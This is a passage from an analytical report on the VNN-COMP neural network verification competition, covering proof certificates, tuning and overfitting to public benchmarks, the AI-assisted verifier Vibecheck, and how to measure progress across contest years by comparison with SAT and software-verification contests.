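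Certificates for hard problems can be large. α,β-CROWN needed 7.2 million cases for ACAS Xu before clipping was added. If each split creates two cases, about half of these are final cases that a certificate would have to cover. Each network has 300 units, so storing one four-byte weight per unit would take about 4 gigabytes for the whole benchmark, and more if the certificate also had to justify the limits inside the network. A certificate that listed only the splits would be much smaller, but the checker would have to compute the weights, repeating much of the verifier's work. Clipping and other techniques that reduce the number of cases could therefore shrink certificates even when they save little running time, although the clipping steps would need justification too.

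Contests for logical solvers already require certificates. In the yearly SAT Competition, programs decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a formula. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules. A solver that answers "unsat" must write a proof, and the answer counts only if a checker confirms the proof in time. Each team picks one of three sets of checking tools, which other researchers have formally verified. In the main track, a solver has 5,000 seconds per formula and the checker has 45,000.

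Those 45,000 seconds are 12.5 hours for a single proof, while an entire VNN-COMP benchmark is supposed to fit into six hours. Checking seldom takes that long. Codel and colleagues report that it takes roughly as long as solving, and much less with the LRAT format, in which proofs list the earlier steps that each new step relies on. If the same held for neural networks, compulsory certificates might at most double the contest's computing time. Memory could also be a problem. In the 2025 SAT Competition, some runs crashed while checking big proofs on machines with 30 gigabytes of memory.

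Proofs about neural networks would be harder to standardise than proofs about logical formulas, which have an exact meaning that every solver and checker shares. A checker for networks would have to define each ONNX operation exactly and use reliable bounds for curved functions such as softmax. Even then, a proof about the network in exact arithmetic would not cover rounding in the program that runs. The 2025 and 2026 VNN-COMP reports both describe compulsory unsat proofs as a longer-term goal.

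Under such a rule, SobolBox would have earned nothing for its unsat answers, and ACT would have had to submit 200 proofs for the vision transformers. The SAT Competition also disqualifies a solver that submits an invalid solution or answers "unsat" on a formula known to be satisfiable. In VNN-COMP's 2026 regular track, eight of the thirteen tools had at least one answer marked wrong, including α,β-CROWN, which had one. If the organisers had disqualified all eight, Vibecheck would have won.

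## Tuning tools to known benchmarks

A verifier can score higher because its developers tuned it to the contest's benchmarks, even if all its answers are correct. The 2026 schedule left about seven weeks between the deadline for new benchmarks and the deadline for tools, but most of the benchmarks were older. Of the 24 regular benchmarks, 15 have a date of 2024 or earlier in their names. Many of them use a random seed to change the properties, but the networks generally stay the same, so teams can study those networks for years.

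### Four practices called overfitting

A tool overfits a benchmark when it improves on a contest's known problems but not on comparable new ones. People use "overfitting" loosely for at least four practices, some of which are ordinary engineering.

The most common form of tuning is choosing settings for each benchmark. A verifier has many options, such as how long to search for a counterexample before attempting a proof, whether to split inputs or neurons, and how many cases to process at once. A team can try combinations on each benchmark and store the best one, which the tool loads when it recognises the benchmark from the network file. This is legitimate, because a company that checked the same network every week would do it too. But an engineer can't tell from the resulting score how the tool would perform on a network for which nobody has tuned it. To measure that, the organisers would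 have to run the tool again with the same settings on every benchmark.

Teams also add support for the operations that appear in the contest. Brix and colleagues report that in 2023 the α,β-CROWN team extended branch and bound from ReLU units to other functions, and cited the power-grid benchmark as an example of what this made possible. The extension was general, so it also helps with networks unrelated to power grids. Support can also be less complete, as in Agate, the 2026 prototype, which handled most common operations but not those whose output shape depends on the input. A fair test of support would count how many networks from outside the contest each tool can load and analyse.

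Such differences can divide the field sharply, as on the drone-stability benchmark, whose network has only 275 parameters and six inputs. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 of the properties that hold, and no other tool proved any. On such a small network, this split probably has more to do with a particular capability that only those two tools had than with general strength.

A third practice is to specialise the algorithm. FastBATLLNN, for example, is openly specialised for two-level lattice networks. SobolBox's search for inputs made of zeros and ones is less specialised, since it would work on any network with binary inputs, but in the contest it mainly helps on the translated logical formulas. Specialisation is a problem only if users expect the tool to work more widely. One way to detect it is to change a network's structure slightly and see whether performance drops sharply.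 A verifier built to merge ReluSplitter's paired units, for example, might fail if each neuron were split into three units instead of two.

Exploiting particular instances, by contrast, is cheating. ACAS Xu is the benchmark most vulnerable to this because its 186 problems never change. A program with 47 stored counterexamples and a list of the 139 properties that hold would score 100 without verifying anything. No published tool description mentions anything like this. The closest is SobolBox, which saves the output ranges it has computed and reuses them in later runs. This is harmless as long as the store is empty when the contest begins.

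Organisers could check for stored answers by reordering the neurons within each layer, which changes the network file but not the function it computes, and by slightly changing the input bounds. A verifier that doesn't rely on stored answers would solve about as many instances as before.

### What the teams say about their settings

The contest lets teams tune their tools. Ladner and colleagues state that every tool runs with parameters its own team supplies, and the descriptions in the 2026 report show how differently the teams tune.

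NNV's developers write that they "tailor the solver approach depending on the benchmark at hand". All of their variants start by searching for counterexamples. The first attempt at a proof may then use a rough method or the exact one, depending on the size of the network and its input. PyRAT's developers write that their tool chooses by type of problem, splitting the inputs on small networks and the neurons on larger ReLU networks. The two approaches can look identical during a competition, but a rule based on size still applies to a new network, whereas somebody has to extend a list of benchmarks by hand.

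The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate competition version "only for reproducing competition results" and directs everyone else to the main version. The published scores therefore come from a program that the team does not recommend for other uses. Keeping a frozen copy is good scientific practice and does not by itself prove heavy tuning. The team also notes that certain benchmarks require a Gurobi licence, so the tool evidently uses different methods on different benchmarks.

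NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no parameter tuning and "works out of the box" on the contest's problems. If so, some of α,β-CROWN's lead over NeuralSAT may come from tuning rather than better algorithms. Agate's developer, David Shriver, reports making only one adjustment, which was to use smaller batches for benchmarks with large networks.

These accounts come from the teams themselves, and no team reports how many hours it spent on tuning or how much the tuning helped. Ladner and colleagues list "the reduction of tool tuning" among their ideas for future contests, but the 2026 rules do not limit tuning.

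### What tuning gains

Automated configuration replaces the expert who adjusts settings by hand. The user supplies a program with adjustable options, a set of training problems and a measure of cost, usually the running time with an extra charge for unsolved problems. The search then looks for the settings θ with the lowest average cost over the n training problems:

C(θ) = (1/n) × (cost on problem 1 + … + cost on problem n)

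ParamILS, a standard tuning method, starts from one group of settings, changes one option at a time, keeps improvements, and occasionally makes several random changes to escape a dead end. SMAC, another standard method, builds a statistical model that predicts how well untried settings will perform, and uses it to decide what to run next. In *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026), AI agents read a solver's documentation, source code and earlier measurements, then propose changes to its command-line options. The agents may change only those options, so they cannot rewrite the solver's reasoning to suit the problems.

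König, Hoos and van Rijn (2022) tuned the mixed-integer solver inside two older neural network verifiers and reported that average computing time fell by factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus. Both tools pass most of their work to a general solver whose default settings were not designed for neural networks, so tuning could speed them up a lot.

*Cubing for Tuning* (2025) reports more mixed results for Marabou, a verifier that competed in earlier contests. Its method, TACO, splits a problem into many smaller ones and uses them to find a good strategy for the original. For the vast majority of the problems, it found no strategy different from Marabou's default. But in runs without parallel processing, on a set of 235 problems about patterns of neuron activity, a configuration from TACO solved about twice as many as the default. On a second set, whose networks have at most 20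 inputs, it was more than twice as fast. The paper cites earlier findings that splitting the inputs works better on networks with few inputs. A tool could apply that rule to networks it has never seen.

TACO also shows that a tool can be tuned without a public problem set. It learns from pieces of the problem it is solving, so it could tune itself to a secret benchmark just as well if the time limit were long enough for the search.

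Kaulen and Hoos devoted a paper to tuning α,β-CROWN, *Automated Algorithm Configuration of α,β-CROWN* (2026). Kaulen cites it in his description of SuperSimple when he notes that leading verifiers are complex to configure. He says his simple tool is meant to show what non-experts can expect to achieve.

Results on the Challenging Certified Training benchmark give a rough estimate of how much the α,β-CROWN team's preparation helped there. In Kaulen's own runs, the standard configuration of α,β-CROWN solved 24 of the 60 problems within 100 seconds and another 18 within 1,000. If the running times of those 18 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about ten would finish within the contest's average of 360 seconds, for a total of 34, though the actual total could be anywhere from 24 to 42. The competition version solved 38. The difference of four could come from tuning, other changes to the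 tool or faster hardware.

Tuning can also appear to help when it has only picked up luck. Suppose that a benchmark has 20 borderline instances, each of which any setting has an even chance of solving. A typical setting solves ten. The number varies from one setting to another with a standard deviation of

√(20 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.2,

so the best of 20 equally good settings will solve about 14. A team that picks this setting will believe it has gained four instances, but on newly drawn instances the expected number is ten again. The contest's random seeds guard against this error where they produce new properties. They do not protect against settings that suit one particular network, because the network does not change.

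### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model. They call the tool "vibe-coded", meaning that they told an AI system what they wanted instead of writing the code themselves. Bak described the process in a July 2026 blog post, *Verifying Neural Networks with Vibe Coding*, and the code is public.

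Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 points in the regular track, 97% of α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0, and 574 out of 600 in the extended track. It had or shared the highest score on 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks. The organisers marked none of its answers wrong, including the 153 it gave on the two benchmarks designed to expose errors. Like any tool, it may still have produced false proofs that went undetected, but there is no sign that having AI write the code in two months made it unusually error-prone.

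The most telling comparison is with nnenum, because Wehbe and Bak also belong to the team behind that tool. Bak published nnenum in 2021, and the team was still improving it in 2026. It solved 1,378 regular instances that year, while Vibecheck solved 3,108. The two tools ran on different machines and nnenum entered only about half of the benchmarks, so the comparison says little about star sets as a method. It does show how much more the same researchers could build in two months with an AI agent. Bright, the next best of the new entries, scored 1,000.5, though it supports fewer kinds of network. (The teams' descriptions do not say how much the others relied on AI.)

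Vibecheck caught up with the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, but did not prove more properties on any benchmark in either track. It was also slower on some easy problems, a difference that does not affect the score. On the first ten ACAS Xu instances, it took 3.5 seconds on average, about twice as long as α,β-CROWN.

### Cheap engineering or an easy target?

Vibecheck's result could mean that building a good verifier now takes little work, or that a public problem set is an unusually easy target for an AI agent. The contest provides problems in a standard format, a numerical score, results from earlier years to check answers against, and the source code of the leading tool. An agent can change its program, run it and immediately see whether the score improved. If the second conclusion is right, Vibecheck should do worse on problems that were new in 2026, because its developers had less time with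 them and no earlier results to check against.

Five of the scored benchmarks were new. The table shows the share of instances that three tools solved on each.

| New benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging Certified Training | 63.3% | 55.0% | 26.7% |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 100% | 76% | 80% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 100% | 100% | 100% |
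| Smart Turn | 100% | 100% | 0% |

On these five new benchmarks, Vibecheck solved an average of 92% as many instances as α,β-CROWN, compared with 97% on the 25 older benchmarks in the two tracks, counting revised versions as old. Overfitting would produce a gap in this direction, but most of the gap comes from isomorphic ACAS Xu. Without that benchmark, the average for the new ones rises to 96%. Vibecheck's worst result relative to α,β-CROWN was on an old benchmark, the traffic signs.

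The two ties also provide little evidence about proofs, because every solved instance of monotonic ACAS Xu and Smart Turn was a counterexample. On the other three new benchmarks, Vibecheck proved 88 properties, 82% as many as α,β-CROWN's 107. On the older benchmarks, it proved 98% as many. However, many of the older problems are so easy that both tools prove everything, which pushes the 98% figure towards 100%.

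Comparing similar problems is fairer. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, both from 2022, test the robustness of image classifiers, as Challenging Certified Training does. The next table gives the number of instances each tool solved and, in brackets, that number as a share of α,β-CROWN's.

| Tool | CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet | Challenging Certified Training |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 337 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 336 (99.7%) | 33 (87%) |
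| NeuralSAT | 273 (81%) | 20 (53%) |
| PyRAT | 229 (68%) | 16 (42%) |

All three rivals fell further behind α,β-CROWN on the new benchmark, though Vibecheck's gap grew the least. Even NeuralSAT, which its developers say they do not tune, fell from 81% to 53%. This suggests that the new problems were harder for all the tools, or that sampling them by α,β-CROWN's running times favoured that tool. It is not evidence that Vibecheck was more closely fitted to the old benchmarks than the other tools were.

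Isomorphic ACAS Xu is better evidence of a weakness. The benchmark exists only in version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, and its name suggests properties that compare two networks of the same shape. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck all solved every instance of the ordinary ACAS Xu problems. On the isomorphic ones, α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties, PyRAT 40 and Vibecheck 34. PyRAT's developers say their version of zonotopes, which tracks relations between inputs and networks, helps with such properties. Vibecheck may have lacked an equivalent because the older benchmarks never required one. But CORA, a much older tool, proved only 28.

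The results therefore favour the view that engineering now takes much less effort, but they do not show that an agent could have found the methods that α,β-CROWN's developers worked out over several years. Vibecheck handled image classifiers, power grids, controllers and transformers, and it stayed close to the best tool on most new problems, which a program that had merely memorised the old benchmarks could not have done. But its developers combined mostly known techniques, and they could learn from a competitor's open code and years of published results. Bak has also helped run the contest since 2021, so he knew what to ask for and could recognise a mistaken approach. Someone without that knowledge might have needed much longer. The evidence shows that an expert with an agent can quickly reproduce the state of the art where the problems are public and the score is automatic.

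Automated tuning also makes the contest a weaker measure of progress. Tuning a tool to 30 benchmarks used to take a team months, which limited how much of it anyone could do. An AI agent can tune a tool to each benchmark separately for as long as someone pays for it, so future scores may rise faster than performance on unfamiliar networks.

### How contests for logical solvers handle tuning

Contests for logic solvers have dealt with tuning for longer. In the main SAT Competition, a solver normally runs with the same settings on every formula. This rewards good defaults, but a company can learn little from the results about how well a solver could do on the company's own formulas after tuning.

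*The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* (Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition, held in 2013 and 2014, that measured how well solvers performed after automated tuning. Each team submitted a solver and a list of its adjustable options. For each family of formulas, the organisers tuned every solver automatically on training formulas and scored it on separate test formulas, so a setting that did well in training by luck had no advantage in the scoring. All solvers got the same tuning budget, so no team could gain by spending more time on adjustments.

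VNN-COMP falls between these two designs. Its teams may tune for each benchmark, as in the Configurable SAT Solver Challenge, but they choose their own methods and can spend as long as they like. The final test also often uses the same networks they tuned on. A high score may therefore reflect a better algorithm or more time spent tuning, and readers can't tell which from the results.

More recent work with AI agents offers a closer parallel to Vibecheck. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), by Yu, Liang and colleagues at NVIDIA, describes SATLUTION, a system in which language-model agents rewrite whole SAT solvers. The agents started with solvers entered in the 2024 SAT Competition and changed their code. The system checked that each new solver's answers were correct, measured its speed on the 2024 formulas and kept the improvements. The resulting solvers beat the human-designed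 winners of the 2025 competition on the 2025 formulas.

Since the agents had worked with the 2024 formulas, this is good evidence that their improvements carried over to new problems. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar applications, because consecutive competitions use similar kinds of formula. The researchers also ran the comparison themselves and did not enter the 2025 contest. Still, the study kept its development and test problems separate, which Vibecheck's result does not. It also suggests that an agent can use a public problem set to improve a program without making the program useless on other problems.

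### A test with held-out benchmarks

VNN-COMP could measure overfitting directly if it kept some problems secret until after the deadline for changing code and settings. Each team would submit its tool with two groups of settings, one default used on every network and a tuned group that may vary between known benchmarks. The tuned group would have to include a rule for choosing settings on a network the tool does not recognise.

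Let T and D be the shares of instances that the tool solves with tuned and default settings. The part of the tuning gain that fails to carry over is:

G = (T_known − D_known) − (T_new − D_new)

Suppose a tool solves 80% of the known problems with tuned settings and 70% with its defaults. On the new problems, it solves 66% with tuned settings and 62% with its defaults. The default version's 8-point fall shows that the new problems are harder, which explains most of the tuned version's 14-point fall. The gain from tuning shrinks from 10 points to 4, so G is 6 points.

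A small G would not rule out overfitting, because developers may have chosen the defaults, and even the algorithm, with the old benchmarks in mind. If a leading tool's advantage over a simple reference such as SuperSimple shrank on several new benchmarks of similar difficulty, that would probably mean the tool as a whole was fitted to the old ones.

The new problems should differ from the old ones by varying amounts, so that the results show what went wrong:

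| Held-out problems | What a drop in performance would suggest |
|---|---|
| Known networks with shuffled neurons and new properties | Stored answers or lucky settings |
| New networks trained by the same recipe | Settings fitted to particular networks |
| New networks with a different structure but familiar operations | A specialised algorithm |
| Networks from a new application | Missing support for operations or properties |

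The second row would be easy to add. For example, someone could retrain the α,β-CROWN team's CIFAR-100 networks from different random starting points and filter the test images as before. That person should be from outside the team, so that no competitor has seen the new networks.

Keeping problems secret is harder in a field where competitors propose most of them and help run the contest. Proposers without a tool in the contest, such as Collins Aerospace, could supply some of the held-out sets. They could publish a cryptographic hash of the files before the deadline, which would prove later that nobody had changed the problems without revealing them early. They should also announce in advance which operations and network sizes will appear. Otherwise, tools may fail only because they weren't set up for them, and the results for the first three rows would be hard to interpret.

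The test would cost at most about $67 per tool. One run of a benchmark like CIFAR-100 takes at most 5.6 hours, so running both groups of settings on a known and a new set would take up to about 22 hours, at three dollars an hour. If tuned and default settings gave different results on a tenth of the instances, 200 instances per set would be enough to detect a G of about 6 points. Detecting a G of 3 points would take four times as many. Using several networks in each set would help more than adding instances, since settings can suit one network by chance.

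A simpler version needs no new rules. Anyone could run the 2026 versions of Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN, unchanged, on the new benchmarks proposed for 2027. Ladner and colleagues list the exact version of Vibecheck that competed, and α,β-CROWN's competition version is public too. If Vibecheck stayed as close to α,β-CROWN as it was in 2026, that would be strong evidence of general ability. If it fell back to the level of PyRAT and NeuralSAT, its second place would have owed much to early access to the problems.

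## Measuring progress from one year to the next

α,β-CROWN scored 1,200 points in the regular track in 2024, 1,566.9 in 2025 and 2,344.0 in 2026. Its total nearly doubled in two years because the number of benchmarks doubled, from 12 to 24. As a share of the maximum, its score slipped from 100% to 98%. Neither trend is good evidence about whether verifiers improved, because almost everything that goes into a total changes between contests.

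### Why totals do not carry over

The share of instances solved is no better a measure of progress than the total score. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular-track instances in 2025 (95.4%) and 3,164 of 3,373 in 2026 (93.8%). On the 16 benchmarks that were in the regular track in both years, its share rose from 95.4% to 96.5%. The overall share fell because the regular track gained eight harder benchmarks, on which α,β-CROWN solved 83% of the instances. Seven of the eight came from the previous year's extended track.

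A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. The ReluSplitter benchmark had 220 instances in 2025, and α,β-CROWN solved 171 of them (78%). In 2026 it had 120, and α,β-CROWN solved them all. The share solved by PyRAT rose from 35% to 78% and by NNV from 2% to 48%, which suggests that the new instances were easier. The drone-stability benchmark changed more. According to Brix and colleagues, the 2024 version contained the drone's actual equations of motion, including sines and cosines. The proposers replaced these equations with a small ReLU network in 2025, so the 2024 and 2025 results are for different problems.

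A tool's score also depends on its rivals. On the vision transformers (ViT), α,β-CROWN solved 125 instances in 2025 and 123 in 2026, but its score fell from 100 to 61.5 because ACT had entered.

File formats and scoring rules can affect a tool's results more than its algorithms do. NeuralSAT came last in 2024 with zero points and second in 2025 with 1,430.2. Brix and colleagues explain that in 2024 it lost points for correct answers in an unexpected format. Much of the rise therefore comes from fixing the output, whatever else its developers improved.

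Teams also change machines. PyRAT ran without a GPU in 2024 and 2025 and with one in 2026. On NN4Sys, the benchmark of networks used in computer systems, it solved 40 of 194 instances in 2025 and 163 in 2026. The GPU, new code and better settings could each explain much of that increase.

### Five benchmarks that persisted

Results on a single benchmark are easier to compare. The table covers five benchmarks that have stayed in the competition for several years. The instance counts and time limits are from 2026, and the last two columns show how many instances the best tool solved.

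| Benchmark | Instances | Limit for each | 2021 to 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 116 s | Same problems; 139 proofs in 2021 and 138 in 2024, out of 139 possible | 186 | 186 |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 20 min on average | Added in 2022 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 s | Four networks and 200 to 300 s in 2022; two networks and 100 s in 2024 | 129 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 100 s | Part of the CIFAR-100 benchmark in 2022; separate in 2024 | 175 | 178 |
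| ViT | 200 | 100 s | Added in 2023 | 125 | 123 |

The entries for NNV on CIFAR-100 in 2025 and ACT on ViT in 2026 leave out disputed answers. The 2021 proofs are from nnenum and the 2024 proofs are from α,β-CROWN, as Zhou and colleagues reprint them in their paper on clipping.

Only ACAS Xu has exactly the same problems every year. The VGGNet16 instances evidently changed, since four tools found a counterexample in 2025 and none did in 2026. The other three benchmarks use a random seed to select images.

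CIFAR-100 seems to show the most progress, with 31 more instances solved in 2026 than in 2025. NeuralSAT can serve as a rough check on this gain because Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. list the same version for both years, and it ran on the same type of machine. If the listing is right, any change in NeuralSAT's results comes from the instances, the rules or the setup rather than a better algorithm.

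| Benchmark | NeuralSAT 2025 | NeuralSAT 2026 | α,β-CROWN 2025 | α,β-CROWN 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 183 | 186 | 186 |
| CIFAR-100 | 112 | 137 | 129 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet | 153 | 136 | 175 | 177 |
| ViT | 67 | 63 | 125 | 123 |

On CIFAR-100, NeuralSAT solved 22% more instances in 2026 and α,β-CROWN solved 24% more. Most of the winner's apparent progress therefore probably comes from easier conditions. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large swing, because if each year's 200 images are a fresh random draw, the difference between two years has a standard deviation of about nine instances. Something may have made the 2025 instances harder or slowed the 2025 runs. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 119 properties without its two newest techniques, but in the 2025 contest it proved only 100 with both.

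On TinyImageNet, by contrast, NeuralSAT solved 17 fewer instances in 2026 while α,β-CROWN solved two more, which could mean that α,β-CROWN really improved. But NeuralSAT is an imperfect control, because something in its setup must have changed. It also found three fewer counterexamples on ACAS Xu, whose problems were the same as before, and its measured start-up time fell from 5.9 to 3.2 seconds.

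NeuralSAT is an imperfect control, but its results show how noisy the yearly figures are. They moved by 25 instances on one image benchmark and 17 on the other, apparently without any change to the program. In Zhou and colleagues' controlled tests, the two new techniques together added 12 proofs on CIFAR-100 and nine on TinyImageNet. An improvement of that size could easily be missed in the contest's yearly counts, or appear there when a program had not improved.

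### ACAS Xu: from days to seconds

Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks takes five numbers that describe the situation and scores five possible advisories. The lowest score determines the advice. The benchmark checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 instances (4 × 45 + 6).

Ladner and colleagues recall that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days and that some instances never finished. Reluplex averaged about 2.6 hours per proof on the property about a distant and much slower aircraft. By 2025 three tools (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum) could settle all 186 instances within 116 seconds each. In 2026 the three tools that could do so were α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck.

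α,β-CROWN's 138 proofs in 2024 took about two seconds each on average, far below the time limit. That is more than 4,000 times as fast as Reluplex's average on the slow-aircraft property. This comparison exaggerates the gain, because Reluplex's figure is for one difficult property while α,β-CROWN's is an average over all of them.

The gain came mostly from α,β-CROWN processing more cases per second, rather than from examining fewer. It examined about 52,000 cases per proof, while Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per network.

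Faster hardware explains part of that speed. As a generous estimate, suppose that Reluplex used one processor core in 2017 and could have divided its work perfectly among the 64 virtual processors of the contest's largest CPU machine, each twice as fast as that core. It would have run 128 times as fast and needed about 75 seconds per network, which would meet today's time limit on average without any new ideas.

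Better algorithms must then account for most of the rest. In 2021 nnenum took about 1.5 seconds per proof without a GPU, 50 times as fast as the imaginary Reluplex. If the slow-aircraft property was several times harder than average, the true factor is smaller, perhaps around ten. Direct evidence also comes from tests on the same hardware, where clipping alone cut α,β-CROWN's time by about 40%.

It's harder to measure how much researchers' long familiarity with the ACAS Xu networks contributed. The networks have been a standard test since 2017, so researchers have had years to find settings that suit them. But the leading tools don't rely on recognising the files. α,β-CROWN didn't slow down when ReluSplitter rewrote the networks, and Bright, a new entry in 2026, solved 179 of the 186 instances. New teams do use what others learned, such as the rule that splitting the inputs works well when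 there are only a few. That rule also applies to other small networks, so this kind of knowledge is real progress even if much of it came from one benchmark.

The ACAS Xu problems are fixed, so they can still show the progress of weaker tools. NNV solved 110 instances in 2025 and 177 in 2026. The instances and the type of machine were the same in both years, so the increase must come from the software or its settings. Some of the new answers may rest on NNV's probabilistic method instead of a full proof. The leading tools can no longer raise their counts, but the organisers could still compare running times, which their published result files include.

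### Old solvers on new computers

Researchers who build SAT solvers had already faced the same question of how much of their progress came from better algorithms and how much from faster computers. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) set up a contest between two imaginary teams, one running old solvers on a new computer and the other running new solvers on an old computer.

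The old computer, from 1999, had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and 1.5 GB of memory. The new one, from 2019, had a 2.6 GHz Xeon processor and 128 GB of memory. Fichte and colleagues chose three solvers from each era and gave each solver 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. They also ran the old solvers on the old computer and the new solvers on the new one. The table shows how many formulas each solver solved.

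| Computer | Grasp (1996) | zChaff (2001) | siege (2003) | Glucose (2016) | CaDiCaL (2019) | MapleSAT (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 73 | 48 | 37 | 106 | 98 | 77 |
| 2019 | 76 | 71 | 93 | 188 | 190 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved an average of 94 formulas, compared with 80 for the old solvers on the new computer. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware.

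The averages also show why nobody can divide the total gain into a hardware share and an algorithm share. Old solvers on the old computer solved 53 formulas on average. A new computer alone added 27, and new solvers alone added 41. Together they added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains.

The time limit explains much of this. Suppose a formula would take an old solver on an old computer 100 times the limit. If a new solver is 20 times as fast and a new computer is also 20 times as fast, either one alone would still exceed the limit, but both together would solve the formula in a quarter of it. Modern solvers may also depend on modern hardware. Fichte and colleagues note that solvers that simplify the formula during the search benefit especially from current processors.

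The new computer helped some solvers much more than others. Grasp settled only three more formulas, while siege settled 56 more. The hardware effect measured with a single old solver would therefore depend heavily on which solver was chosen.

The choice of formulas matters too. Fichte and colleagues rejected one older collection because it was too easy for modern solvers, and avoided the newest ones because many of their formulas were too big for the 1999 computer. They chose a set, drawn from contests in 2009 and 2012, that other researchers had often used to tune solvers. This may have favoured the new team, whose solvers, unlike the old ones, could have been tuned on these formulas. Fichte and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other formulas or solvers.

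Finding and running the old programs was difficult. The source code of siege seems to be lost, and a surviving copy of another well-known solver, BerkMin, would not run on any recent version of Linux. Some solvers crashed or solved fewer formulas when the researchers compiled them for 64-bit systems. But the input format had not changed since 1993, so old solvers could still read newer formulas.

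### Has SAT solving stalled?

Two leading researchers, Joao Marques-Silva in 2019 and Karem Sakallah in 2023, argued that there had been no major breakthrough in SAT solver performance for nearly two decades. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The SAT Museum* by running the winners of past contests on one computer.

They collected 24 solvers, including most winners since 2002, the winner of a first contest in 1992, and Grasp from 1997. They repaired the code so that it would compile with modern compilers and ran every solver on processors from 2016, with 5,000 seconds per formula. Since all the solvers used the same hardware, any difference between them had to come from the software.

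Biere and colleagues used the formulas from six contests, held in 2002, 2011, 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022, because a single set might have favoured some solvers. Newer solvers generally solved more formulas than older ones on all six sets, including the 2011 set. Laurent Simon, one of the founders of the modern contest series, had suggested that the progress might disappear on that set, and that recent contests select formulas in a way that favours newer solvers.

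Later winners did not always beat earlier ones. The 2019 winner came first on the formulas from 2002, ahead of three later winners, and the 2021 winner beat the 2022 winner on the formulas from 2022. Biere and colleagues found that progress was slow in most years, with larger jumps every three to five years. One jump came around 2005, when solvers began to simplify formulas before the search. Another came in 2016 or 2019, depending on the set of formulas.

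These results refute the claim that solvers had stopped improving, but they partly support the sceptics, because results often changed very little from one year to the next. The argument about a "breakthrough" also depends on whether many moderate improvements count as one.

Biere and colleagues name two weaknesses in their study. They all compete in the SAT contest or help to run it, so they have an interest in showing that it produces progress. New solvers may also be tuned to the formulas from old contests, because developers test on them. The 2022 winner, for example, was built on the 2021 winner, and its developers could use the 2021 formulas to improve it. They are less likely to have tuned it for the 2002 formulas, which is why the older sets are useful.

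Progress on contest formulas does not always carry over to other uses. Biere and colleagues cite a study by Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, who used SAT solvers as components of programs that satisfy as many constraints as possible. In these programs, the contest winners from 2016 to 2020 did no better than MiniSat, a solver first released in 2003, except on two families of problems. In another application, however, a recent solver beat MiniSat by a large margin. Comparing old and new solvers only on contest problems would miss such differences.

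The SAT contest also has an advantage over VNN-COMP in how it selects its formulas. In recent years, at least 75% of them have been new, and no research group could supply more than 14 of the 400. In VNN-COMP's 2026 regular track, one competing team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks.

### What the software verification contest does

SV-COMP, the yearly contest for tools that verify ordinary computer programs, also changes its problems from year to year. It keeps them in a public collection and uses a fixed version of that collection for each contest. The organisers also archive the competing tools, so researchers can later run one year's tools on another year's problems.

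A shared program, BenchExec, measures processor time and memory and enforces the limits, which have long been 15 minutes and 15 GB per problem. The organisers also run some tools from earlier years whose teams no longer take part. These tools are not ranked, but readers can use them as a fixed point of comparison.

The meaning of SV-COMP's totals changes as its benchmark collection grows, but its archives allow controlled comparisons, such as Manino and colleagues' comparison of the 2023 and 2024 versions of software verifiers.

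### The same experiment for network verifiers

Much of the material for an archive of neural network verifiers already exists. The contest reports for 2024 to 2026 link to the exact version of nearly every tool, and the α,β-CROWN team keeps a separate copy of its entry for each of those years. The organisers' public evaluation platform runs tools in containers, which can preserve the software libraries a tool needs.

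A first experiment could run α,β-CROWN's three frozen versions on the five benchmarks in the table above. If every instance ran to its time limit, each version would take 29 hours, and all three would cost about $260 at $3 an hour. All three should run on the same instances, taken from several contest years, because newer versions may be better adapted to older problems.

Repeating the runs on a second machine would separate hardware from software, as in the Time Leap Challenge. The contest still offers a machine with a V100, a GPU from 2017, which could serve as the old computer. A current data-centre GPU could be the new one. Let N(s, h) be the number of instances that software s solves on hardware h. Then:

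hardware gain = N(old, new) − N(old, old)

software gain = N(new, old) − N(old, old)

joint gain = N(new, new) − N(new, old) − N(old, new) + N(old, old)

The joint gain appears only when software and hardware both improve. For the SAT solvers, it was 191 − 94 − 80 + 53 = 70 formulas, more than either separate gain. It could also be large for verifiers, because their leading method was designed around GPUs. That method bounds thousands of cases at once, so it may gain little on a machine that can process only a few at a time.

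The researchers should record the time each instance took as well as whether the tool solved it. They could then plot the results for any time limit and see improvements on benchmarks such as ACAS Xu, where the best tools already solve every instance. They should also count proofs and counterexamples separately and check all counterexamples under the same rule, because the rules changed between 2025 and 2026.

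Settings are a harder problem. A verifier's 2024 version has no settings tuned for a 2026 benchmark, so it might fail there for lack of tuning rather than because its algorithm is worse. The held-out test described earlier, which compares default and tuned settings, would help distinguish these two causes.

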